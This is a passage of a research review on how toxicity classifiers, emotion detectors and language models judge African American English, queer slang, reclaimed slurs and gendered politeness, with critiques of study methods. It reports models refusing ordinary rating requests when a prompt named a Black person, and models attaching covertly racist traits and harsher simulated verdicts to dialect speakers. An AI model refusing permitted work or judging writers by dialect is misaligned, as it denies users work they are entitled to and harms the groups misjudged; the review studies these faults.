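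Without extra information, workers answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings when asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone. The share fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they knew the author's likely race. When asked whether the tweet was offensive to them personally, workers answered "yes" in 26.9% of ratings without extra information, 23.2% when they knew the dialect and 18.0% when they knew the likely race. Only the effect of race was statistically significant for this second question.

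A fall of more than a fifth is large for a sentence or two of extra text. But besides learning the dialect, the workers read instructions saying that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The instructions named the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE, and one worked example, "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", was already marked "not toxic". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of being told how to treat two common words. In a sense, it was an early test of a word-level remedy, applied to the annotators instead of the classifier.

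Other explanations are possible. Sap and colleagues point out that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would be easy when the task mentions the author's race. They report results only for AAE tweets, so the instructions may have made workers more lenient about all tweets. Each worker also supplied about 50 to 80 ratings on average, and the paper describes a plain t test with no adjustment for strict or lenient individuals. The same weakness undermined the POPQUORN results. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance (p well below 0.001) suggests.

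Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know whether the drop in offensive ratings would have reduced the false positives. This is especially uncertain because so many of the AAE tweets in these datasets were selected for containing a suspect word.

### Later tests of toxicity tools

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, extended the work to six ready-made tools and to speech. Three of the tools rate toxicity: Perspective, Detoxify and a version of Detoxify that its developers trained to be less biased. The other three, VADER, TextBlob and Flair, rate sentiment, or how positive or negative a text is. The researchers ran the tools on tweets, subtitles of YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with African Americans and with white residents of Ohio.

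AAE was measured by counting expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries. On Twitter, the top-scoring fifth of tweets with no such expression had Perspective scores of at least 0.25, compared with around 0.55 for tweets with one or more. A regression that controlled for swearing, sexual words and grammar still found that AAE expressions affected Perspective's scores in all three settings, though on Twitter the effect of swearing was about four times as large. For the less biased version of Detoxify, AAE expressions had no significant effect on Twitter scores but did affect scores for the film reviews and interviews.

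Resende and colleagues then searched the transcripts for pairs of sentences with similar meanings and very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews the figures were much closer, at 48% and 37%.

This seems to answer the objection that AAE texts might have harsher content, but the measure of dialect is doubtful. The white Ohioans used as many "AAE expressions" per sentence as the African American interviewees. The dictionary evidently contains many expressions that are now general American slang, so the results for speech may reflect informality more than AAE. The standard for "similar meaning" was also loose, since it required only a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

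Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, repeated the Twitter comparison with toxic-bert, a freely available classifier trained on data from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. On 10,000 tweets in each variety, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for white-aligned English. The average score for "identity hate" was almost nine times as high for AAE, though low in both groups (0.046 and 0.005). Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of very high scores pulls the average up. Ghimire found that AAE tweets were flagged more often at every threshold except the extremes, and concluded that no threshold is fair to both groups. He calls these flags false positives on the assumption that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

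All these studies infer dialect at least partly from vocabulary, and the classifiers are mostly several years old. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, still takes its main figures on AAE from the two 2019 papers. The newest systems have had less scrutiny, but a recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. It tested how well language models and dedicated moderation models recognise reclaimed slurs. Agreement with human judgements (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the slurs. For the n-word, nearly every model did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

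Models built for moderation did not do consistently better than general-purpose ones in that audit, so a website cannot solve the problem just by buying a specialist product. But the audit covers only slurs, the hardest case, so it does not show how current models treat habitual "be" or multiple negation.

### False anger and missed joy

In their research on emotion detection, Dorn and colleagues asked AAE speakers to label the AAE texts. The error rates they report therefore do not depend on how outsiders read the dialect, which is an advantage over most of the work on toxicity.

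They started from 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and gave each one a "dialect density", the average of its scores for a list of AAE features. The list includes habitual "be", "done" for completed actions (as in "she done left already"), missing forms of "to be" (as in "she a nurse"), the n-word and the grammatical uses of "ass". The method still relies on the text alone, but much of the list is grammar, so a tweet can score high without any taboo word. The average density was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.68).

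Dorn and colleagues selected 875 tweets, about half of them with a high density of AAE features. Twelve annotators marked each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three of the twelve were African American speakers of AAE, and only their labels counted for the high-density tweets. Labels from all twelve could count for the other tweets, which represent general American English.

Dorn and colleagues tested seven systems. NRC is a list that links words to emotions. SpanEmo and a version of RoBERTa trained on emotion labels are classifiers that researchers often use to study social media. The other four are language models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, a small DeepSeek model, and Latimer, which its developers built on GPT and trained further on texts from a wider range of communities. NRC, Llama and DeepSeek did so badly on the tweets overall that the researchers compared error rates by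 dialect only for the other four systems.

SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of the low-density tweets that were not angry, and in 60% of the high-density ones. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake far less often overall, about 12% of the time, but 2.8 times as often for AAE. The ratio was 2.6 for Latimer and 2.3 for RoBERTa. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly detected disgust 2.9 times as often in AAE and missed joy four times as often, while Latimer missed joy 3.5 times as often. Greater accuracy does not necessarily make a model less biased, and Latimer's broader training seems to have helped only a little.

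SpanEmo gives each emotion a score, and its rates look extreme partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present if its score reached 0.05. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false detections in both groups, but its effect on the ratio between them is unknown. GPT-4o-mini's results don't depend on a threshold because it names the emotions directly.

A more serious weakness is that only three AAE speakers labelled the tweets. Two people labelled 76% of the high-density tweets and one person labelled the remaining 24%. A gap of 35 percentage points across hundreds of tweets is unlikely to come from chance in sampling, but it could in principle reflect the habits of these three people. Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" for this reason.

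Two of their findings make that explanation less likely for anger. The AAE speakers agreed well with each other about it (kappa = 0.71), and they marked it more often than the other annotators did, both in AAE tweets and in the rest. If they had been reluctant to call their own dialect angry, they would have marked it less often. The models detected anger where even these annotators had not. The evidence is less clear for disgust, because the AAE speakers marked it less often in AAE tweets than the other annotators did, and agreed on it less than on anger.

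To see which features mattered, Dorn and colleagues ran regressions that predicted each annotator's and each model's labels from the dialect features in a tweet. They then averaged the size of the coefficients across emotions.

| Feature | AAE speakers | Other annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical "ass" | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The researchers conclude that taboo words influence outsiders and models more than they influence AAE speakers. That is clearly true of outsiders and the n-word. For the models, the difference is modest for "ass" and slight for the n-word, and the averages include only statistically significant coefficients, which tends to exaggerate them. The features explained only 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels and 17% in GPT-4o-mini's. When the researchers looked at anger and disgust separately, every feature they plotted,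 including grammatical ones such as subject-verb agreement, was more closely tied to the models' labels than to the AAE speakers' labels. Profanity is probably part of the cause, but the regressions do not show that it is the main one.

Dorn and colleagues also ran the cheaper models on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. The larger the share of African American residents in a neighbourhood, the more anger the models detected in its tweets (a correlation of 0.27) and the less joy (−0.10). The share of white residents had a correlation of −0.51 with anger. Nobody labelled these tweets, so we cannot separate the models' errors from real differences in mood or subject. The models included Llama and DeepSeek, whose labels had barely agreed with any human annotator's. Social scientists use such software to estimate well-being from social media. If they mapped Los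 Angeles this way, Black neighbourhoods would appear angrier, and the labelled sample gives good reason to think that some of the difference would be an error.

### Does the EU's limit on emotion recognition cover text?

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and extends to job applicants. The authorities read it too narrowly for it to rule out using a tool like SpanEmo on employees' messages, although it might appear to do so.

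The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban on inferring emotions took effect, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. This means data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice or gait. The ban does not cover a system that infers emotions from written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article", an example the guidelines give, because such a system does not use biometric data. It does cover a system that infers emotions from the way someone types, because keystroke rhythm is behavioural data. An employer therefore may not use software to judge from the voices of call-centre staff whether they are angry, but on the Commission's reasoning the ban does not stop it from running their emails through an emotion classifier. The Act's separate rules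 on AI in employment may still restrict such a tool.

The reasons for the ban also apply to text. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, warn that people express emotions differently across cultures and that emotion recognition can lead to discriminatory outcomes. Dorn and colleagues' results are an example of both.

A court could disagree with the Commission's reading. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The article that contains the ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the biometric condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the article does not use, and argued that the article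 and the definition should match for consistency.

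## How automated style judgements treat women's and queer people's writing

Studies of AAE compare how often a classifier wrongly flags writing by two groups. There is much less evidence of this kind for gender and sexuality. Research on queer writers mostly measures errors on their posts without comparing them to a matching set of posts by other people. The main findings on women concern how software treats words about women, or how people respond to a woman's name.

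"Gender bias" can refer to the gender of the reader, the writer or the person written about. Suppose a man posts a restaurant review complaining about a waitress. A female moderator may judge it more strictly or more leniently than a male colleague would. A classifier may score it differently because men and women tend to word things differently, or because a man's name appears on it. It may also react to the complaint being about a waitress instead of a waiter. Evidence about one of these biases is weak evidence about the others. For example, male and female annotators gave almost the same ratings in POPQUORN, but that does not show that they would judge men's and women's writing alike.

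*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ readers were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. A reader who often flags strangers' comments may still see nothing wrong with a rude joke between queer friends.

### Drag queens and mock impoliteness

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Perspective gave a significant number of the drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists.

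They attribute the high scores to mock impoliteness, meaning rude words used in a setting where they cause no offence. One drag queen wrote of another, "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, add that such exchanges strengthen friendships and help queer people build a "thick skin" against real abuse. The tweet should not count as toxic under Jigsaw's public definition, since it is unlikely to drive its recipient out of the conversation, but an annotator who sees only the words may well assume that it would.

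Mock impoliteness depends on both sides recognising it and consenting to it. Díaz and colleagues point out that a newcomer to the drag community might mistake it for malice, and that some members do not take part. On Twitter, strangers also read messages that the writer meant for friends. A classifier would therefore need information about who is talking to whom, and even the fact that both are drag queens would not always show whether an insult was mock impoliteness.

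The comparison with white nationalists is hard to interpret because it combines two kinds of error. Perspective gave high scores to friendly tweets with rude words and low scores to some racist tweets without them. An account's average score also doesn't show how often a website would act. Suppose a drag queen posts 30 tweets that score 0.9 and 70 that score 0.05, while a white nationalist posts 100 tweets that all score 0.3. Their averages are almost identical, but at Talk's default threshold of 0.8, the drag queen would get 30 warnings and the white nationalist none.

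A better test of unfairness to drag queens would compare their harmless tweets with harmless tweets by other entertainers. Celebrity drag queens are also an unusual sample of LGBTQ+ writers.

### The same post by different authors

Before working on anger in AAE, Rebecca Dorn studied posts by gender-queer people, whose gender identity falls outside social norms and who include transgender and non-binary people. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues took 109 tweets containing slurs from users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They made several versions of each by inserting different slurs from a list of eight, including "queer" and "sissy".

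Six gender-queer annotators judged the posts, with two people rating each version. They rated it once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and once assuming the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author was a member of the group, and 82.4% when they assumed the author was not.

The researchers' instructions to annotators produced some of this gap. They listed nine kinds of harm that counted only if an outsider was responsible, such as using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority. Only two other kinds counted for everyone: causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system. The annotators still had to decide how these rules applied to each post.

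Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). They gave the language models the same definition of harm. When the prompt did not identify the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the posts that annotators considered harmful if written by a group member, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless posts.

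Telling the models that a group member had written the post gave them the fact they needed to apply their explicit rule, but it helped only a little. GPT-3.5's F1 score rose from about 0.3 to 0.39 (on a scale of 0 to 1), and the other two models barely changed. Four worked examples with explanations raised GPT-3.5 to 0.47 and Llama 2 to 0.53, but Mistral got worse. Even in the best case, six out of ten flags on group members' posts were wrong.

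The paper claims that the models did worst on posts that clearly came from a group member, such as those that say "us" about the group. No model's F1 score exceeded 0.24 on these 464 posts. But F1 depends heavily on how common harm is, and the published recall figures suggest that only about 15 of the posts were harmful, so any sizeable number of false alarms would produce a very low score. By a rough calculation, GPT-3.5 without information about the author flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, which is still far too many but fewer than the 80% overall. Clear signs of a queer author probably did not make the models more likely to flag a post.

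These rates also come from unusually difficult posts. The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, so the error rates for everyday posts by gender-queer people should be lower. The study shows that the models made many mistakes, but it included no tweets from other writers, so it can't show whether the models made more mistakes on gender-queer people's tweets.

### Reclaimed words in three communities

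Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, extended this work to 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, "bitch" and the f-word, an anti-gay slur. Between six and nine members of the relevant community (Black people, women or LGBTQ+ people) labelled the posts for each word. The labellers again considered authors from inside and outside the group, but were asked whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech.

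Community members disagreed a great deal about reclaimed language. For posts by group members, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three words. Dorn's annotators had agreed far more often, probably in part because they had a detailed definition of harm to apply. Community members' own preferences seem to vary much more than that agreement would suggest.

Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the two differed by 0.14 on average when annotators imagined an author who was not Black, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective's scores were therefore closer to how annotators judged posts by outsiders. For the f-word, the difference was about 0.3 whether or not the imagined author was an outsider. For "bitch", it was 0.22 for an outsider and 0.18 for a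 woman. Hartmann and colleagues reject treating Perspective's score as a proportion of people, as this comparison does, but their objection applies equally to all three words and cannot easily explain why the n-word stands out.

*Policy Over Purpose* audited newer systems on the same 300 posts and again found that they agreed with community members most on "bitch" and least on the n-word. It treated the majority view of whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory as the correct label. But the annotators' alpha on that question was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. No system can reliably match a majority formed from votes that agree no better than chance, so the very poor results on the n-word may be due as much to the labels as to the systems.

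The results for "bitch" are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about women's writing in general. People of every gender use the word, and Chance and colleagues suggest that Perspective handles the word better because it has become so widespread. They also did not establish that women had written the posts.

Queer slang can cause false alarms even without a reclaimed slur. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, contains only examples that its creators classified as harmless. HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, flagged 31.16% of them as toxic, while a classifier from the Dolma project flagged 7.81%, so a queer writer's risk of being flagged depends heavily on which classifier a website uses. Examples with reclaimed slurs had the highest toxicity scores, but some other terms scored just as high.

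### Politeness and gender in Japanese and Korean

In Japanese and Korean, speakers show politeness through the form of the verb. "Benkyō suru" and "benkyō shimasu" both mean "I will study" in Japanese, but speakers use the first with family and friends and the second with acquaintances. Some other forms sound rough, and others honour the person who performs the action. Linguists have found that people generally expect women to speak more politely than men and to use more honorifics.

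Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, tested whether language models had learned this expectation. For each language, they took ten popular models that predict a missing word and gave them sentences of the form "___ said, 'I will study'", with the verbs at different politeness levels. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to "he" and "she".

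"He" was more likely in all ten Korean models and seven of the ten Japanese ones. The average preference for "he" was weakest when the quoted speaker used informal polite language and strongest with honorific forms. Rough speech in Japanese and formal speech in Korean also favoured "he". The models therefore matched the stereotype only in part, because they associated everyday politeness with women but honorific language with men, although people expect both more from women.

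These associations concern an imaginary speaker. To look for practical consequences, Steinborn and colleagues tested the most downloaded Japanese cyberbullying detector on 979 tweets, about half of them toxic. After each tweet they added a phrase meaning "(said this to him)" or "(said this to her)", and varied the politeness of the verb. The pronoun gives the gender of the tweet's supposed target. The table gives F1 scores for the original detector and for a replacement the researchers trained.

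| Text added to each tweet | Original detector | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| "(he)" | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| "(she)" | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| "(said this to him)", not honorific | 0.20 | 0.82–0.87 |
| "(said this to her)", not honorific | 0.20 | 0.82–0.87 |
| "(said this to him)", honorific | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| "(said this to her)", honorific | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The original detector was poor, and most of the phrases made it worse for both sexes. A bully could exploit this by adding a few words to an insult. However, adding an honorific verb lowered the score only when the target was a woman. Steinborn and colleagues conclude that the detector treats honorific language about women as unusual, and that this leaves women less protected.

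These results call for caution because the honorific verb in the added phrase honours the person who spoke, so it is not really honorific language about the woman or man who was the target. The score of 0.99 is also puzzling, since every tweet got the same phrase, which gives no clue as to which tweets are toxic. The jump from 0.40 would make sense if the detector already ranked toxic tweets above harmless ones almost without error but used a badly placed threshold. Otherwise, the figures may be wrong. The gap between "(he)" at 0.69 and "(she)" at 0.34 is more believable and still large. The F1 scores alone don't show whether the detector missed more abuse of women or raised more false alarms.

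For the replacement, the researchers made 384 variants of eight tweets, with different pronouns and levels of politeness. They trained a multilingual model to represent toxic texts as similar to one another and different from harmless ones. Each tweet kept its label whichever pronoun and verb accompanied it, so the model could learn to ignore both. Its scores for "he" and "she" never differed by more than 0.01.

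This is a promising result for so little training data. But the replacement was trained on phrases very similar to those in the test, and on tweets from the same collection. It may do less well against other tricks or on other sites.

### The same email under a man's or a woman's name

In a popular anecdote, Martin Schneider noticed that a client was being rude to him, then realised that the inbox he shared with his colleague Nicole Hallberg had led the client to mistake him for her. When he corrected the mistake, the client became friendly and cooperative. GOOD's *This guy switched places with a female coworker* recounts that the two then swapped email signatures as an informal experiment. The story is suggestive, but both of them knew about the swap and may have written differently, and there were too few clients to rule out chance.

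A controlled experiment keeps the text the same and assigns the name at random. Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), in *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, did this with 80,000 emails about fictitious start-ups, sent to 28,000 investors. Emails with a woman's name received interested replies at a 9% higher rate than those with a man's name, so a woman's name is evidently not a disadvantage in every setting. But the experiment measured investors' interest, and they may have replied to a promising pitch whatever they thought of its tone.

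Swapping names also detects only reactions to the name. Women might still be at a disadvantage because of how they write, even when readers do not know who the writer is. *Perceived gender and political persuasion* (Combs, Tierney and colleagues, 2023) used a design that can separate the two effects. Real people discussed politics online under randomly assigned male or female avatars, so some women appeared as men and some men as women.

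Both designs would work for software that judges politeness or tone. A researcher could submit the same email to a writing assistant many times, changing only the signature. If a classifier never sees the writer's name, the researcher could instead apply the test used for AAE and compare false positive rates for women's and men's writing.

The closest existing tests varied something other than the writer's name. Dorn's team kept a post containing a slur the same and varied whether the models were told that its writer belonged to the group the slur refers to, but the team asked about harm rather than tone. Steinborn's team swapped "he" and "she", but the pronoun referred to the target of the text, not its writer. Neither result shows whether a tone checker would rate the same blunt email as ruder from Nicole than from Martin.

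## Language models as judges of politeness, offence and character

A toxicity classifier does only the task its developer trained it for, but a general language model, such as those behind chatbots, will rate a text for any quality a user names. To get a politeness score, for example, a user only has to paste in an email and ask for a number from 1 to 5. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of web text, then use human feedback to make its answers more helpful and less harmful.

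This convenience makes disparities harder to trace. Sap and colleagues could look for the source of their classifiers' false positives in the labelled tweets, but a language model can rate the politeness of emails without anyone labelling emails first. The wording of the request can change the score, and the model may refuse to answer. Users can also ask about the person who wrote the text, for example whether they would make a good employee. A more accurate model may still treat groups unequally, as GPT-4o-mini's mistakes about anger in AAE showed.

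### Whose ratings the models match

Readers disagree about politeness and offence, but a language model normally gives a single rating. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) investigated whose opinion that rating comes closest to in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. They had nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, rate the Reddit comments and office emails in POPQUORN from 1 to 5. The prompt asked how "a person" would rate each text and did not mention race or gender. They then calculated an error for each group of annotators:

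error = |model's rating − group's average rating|

If a model rates a comment 2, and White annotators average 2.5 and Black annotators average 3, the model's error is 0.5 for White annotators and 1 for Black annotators. A regression with a baseline for each text estimated how much larger the error was for one group than for another.

For politeness, all nine models were closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators' (by 0.07 to 0.27 points) or Asian annotators' (by 0.11 to 0.21). The paper reports the same pattern for offensiveness, but its detailed results are less uniform. Six models were significantly further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', two showed no significant difference, and one, a small version of Tulu 2, was significantly closer to Black annotators' ratings. Seven models were significantly further from Asian annotators' ratings than from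 White annotators'.

The raters' gender made little difference to how closely the models matched their ratings. Five models' politeness ratings were significantly closer to women's than to men's, but never by more than 0.07 points. Only one model showed a significant gender difference for offensiveness.

### Why a smaller group can look worse served

The comparison by race has a statistical problem. An average of a few ratings is a noisier estimate of a group's opinion than an average of many, and noise raises the measured error even if the model has no bias.

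Suppose that half of Black readers and half of White readers would rate a comment 2, the rest would rate it 4, and the model rates it 3. The model is equally close to both groups. But if only one Black annotator rated the comment, the error for Black annotators is always 1, because that person chose either 2 or 4. If six White annotators rated it, their 2s and 4s partly cancel out in their average, and the error for White annotators is 0.31 on average.

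POPQUORN has this kind of imbalance. Most of its annotators are White, and 497 of its 1,500 comments have no rating from a Black annotator. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample of the ratings. Scaling up that sample gives estimates of about 6.5 ratings per comment from White annotators, compared with 1.6 from Black annotators and 1.4 from Asian annotators on the comments each of those two groups rated.

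If individual ratings vary around a group's true average with a standard deviation of *s*, and the model predicts that average exactly, the expected error with *n* raters is roughly

expected error ≈ 0.8 × *s* / √*n*

The spread of the groups' averages in POPQUORN suggests that *s* is about 1 point. The table compares the gaps that noise alone would produce at that value with the gaps the nine models showed for offensiveness.

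| Annotators | Ratings per comment | Expected error with no bias | Expected gap from White annotators | Measured gap, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.5 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| Asian | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.27 |

An unbiased model could therefore produce gaps as large as any in the offensiveness results. The same calculation for politeness gives gaps of about 0.31 and 0.37, which are also larger than any Sun and colleagues measured.

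Real models do not predict averages exactly, and noise adds less to the gap between groups as their predictions get worse. If a model is a whole point away from the true average of both groups, noise adds only about 0.08 to the gap between Black and White annotators. Noise may therefore explain only part of the results, but the study does not rule it out as the main cause, because the regression adjusts for the text and not for the number of raters. The gaps by gender are close to zero, and this comparison is much more reliable because men and women supplied similar numbers of ratings.

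### Comparing models with individual annotators

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the model with one annotator at a time, so that every comparison contains only one person's noise. Schäfer and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using three randomly chosen ratings of each POPQUORN text. Their regression had a baseline for each annotator and each text, so a few unusually strict annotators could not create a false group difference.

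The gap for Black annotators survived this test, but the gap for Asian annotators and any effect of gender did not. The two models' ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points further on politeness. Age mattered more than race for offensiveness. Each additional year of an annotator's age added about 0.01 points to the difference, so the models' ratings were roughly 0.4 points further from a 65-year-old's than from a 25-year-old's.

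A greater distance from Black annotators' ratings does not prove that the models have learned a White point of view. Black annotators in POPQUORN tended to give higher ratings on both scales. If they also disagreed more among themselves, any single rating would be further from theirs on average, even one chosen to match theirs as closely as possible.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on POPQUORN and two toxicity datasets, and checked whether each model's label exactly matched each annotator's. The models agreed more often with White annotators on POPQUORN, but more often with non-White annotators on the one toxicity dataset that recorded race. The estimated probabilities of agreement with a group stayed between 0.46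 and 0.55. Disagreement among annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than demographics did, though this is partly inevitable, because no single label can match people who chose different ones.

They conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern" when researchers use language models to label data. But their method could easily have missed such under-representation. They put all annotators who were not White into a single category, although Black annotators in POPQUORN rated comments as much more offensive than Hispanic annotators did. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out when groups are combined. Exact agreement is also a crude measure on a five-point scale, because it treats an error of one point the same as an error of four.

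The reversal on the toxicity data is still good evidence against a general rule that language models' judgements are closest to those of White readers. The gap for Black annotators on POPQUORN is probably real, but it is about a fifth of a point, and we do not know how far it extends beyond that dataset.

### Asking for a group's opinion

One possible remedy is to name the group in the prompt. Sun and colleagues asked the same nine models questions such as how offensive "a Black person" would find a text, and measured whether the answers moved closer to that group's ratings. This comparison is sounder than the first because the answers with and without the group's name are measured against the same noisy averages.

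Naming Black people in the prompt had inconsistent effects. For offensiveness, it reduced the error for Black annotators in three models, increased it in three and made no significant difference in three. For politeness, it reduced the error in two models and increased it in five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because of refusals, GPT-3.5 gave no valid rating 71% of the time when the offensiveness prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 23% for a White person and 1% when the prompt named no group. Its apparent improvement for Black annotators therefore seems to be based on less than a third of the comments.

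As a control, Schäfer and colleagues gave the models irrelevant details about an annotator, such as a zodiac sign and a house number, as well as age, race, gender, occupation and education. The demographic details changed ratings by 0.16 to 0.25 points on average, but the irrelevant ones sometimes changed them by more. The researchers found the effects of the demographic details more systematic. Even so, a changed rating is weak evidence that a model has captured how members of a group would respond.

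### Judging the writer by dialect

A model could match Black and White readers equally well and still judge writers of African American English (AAE) more harshly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for this by adapting the matched-guise experiment from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and say what they think of the speakers. The researchers replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets.

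They used 2,019 tweets in AAE with translations into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 tweets in each variety that did not form pairs, because dialect and subject matter tend to go together in real life. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. The strength of an association is the logarithm of a ratio, averaged over many texts:

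association = log (probability of the adjective after AAE / probability after standard English)

A positive score for "lazy" means that the model was more likely to produce the word after AAE. The prompts never mentioned race.

The researchers tested 12 models, from several sizes of GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans chose the traits they associated with various ethnic groups. The models' strongest associations with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy", "rude" and "aggressive". On a scale of how favourable each adjective is, these associations were more negative than any the human studies recorded about African Americans.

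Hofmann and colleagues call these stereotypes covert. The overt stereotypes, which the models expressed when asked directly about African Americans, were much more positive. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they were entirely positive, with adjectives such as "brilliant".

Human feedback seems to have made only the overt stereotypes more favourable. GPT-3 was trained without human feedback and GPT-3.5 with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives that the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For AAE, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 was not significant. Larger models were better at processing AAE but had stronger covert stereotypes. A company that tests its model only by asking about racial groups could therefore wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

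Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against unusual spelling or grammar could not adequately explain the results. They tested this with texts in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with artificial errors. Features of AAE such as habitual "be" and "ain't" also produced negative associations on their own, so the effect does not depend entirely on taboo words.

### Jobs and verdicts

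The same method produced differences in simulated decisions. The models associated AAE with less prestigious occupations. The occupations most strongly linked to AAE included cook, soldier and guard, along with singer and comedian, and the most weakly linked included psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English.

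The trials show that dialect influenced the outcome even though it had no bearing on guilt, but these figures do not predict what would happen in a court. In both dialects, the models convicted more often than not on the basis of an unrelated tweet, which no sensible procedure would do. The researchers also inferred most verdicts from the relative probability of two words, which may not match the answer a model would give after reasoning about a case.

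*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a different pattern in an audit of 14 models, which used paired job applications with overt signs of race. GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. The racial gap reversed in later generations, and models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap. The audit did not test dialect, so its results do not show that a model would treat a cover letter in AAE fairly.

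### Rating two texts side by side

Employers often have to compare candidates, and Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that comparison can widen the disparity. They asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and "GPT-4.0-mini" (presumably GPT-4o-mini) to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann's team used. The models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six pairs of opposites, including politeness and rudeness, and articulation and incoherence. Each model rated the two versions of a tweet separately in one condition and together in another.

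Even when the models rated each version separately, they scored the standard English versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Cohen's *d* measures this gap as the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For articulation, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69, a medium-sized effect, but for determination it was below 0.2. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, and the average *d* for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52%.

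In other versions of Llama that the researchers tested, the bias ran in the same direction, but side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase it. A system should therefore be tested in the way that people will use it, because a model that passes when it rates texts one at a time may fail when it ranks them.

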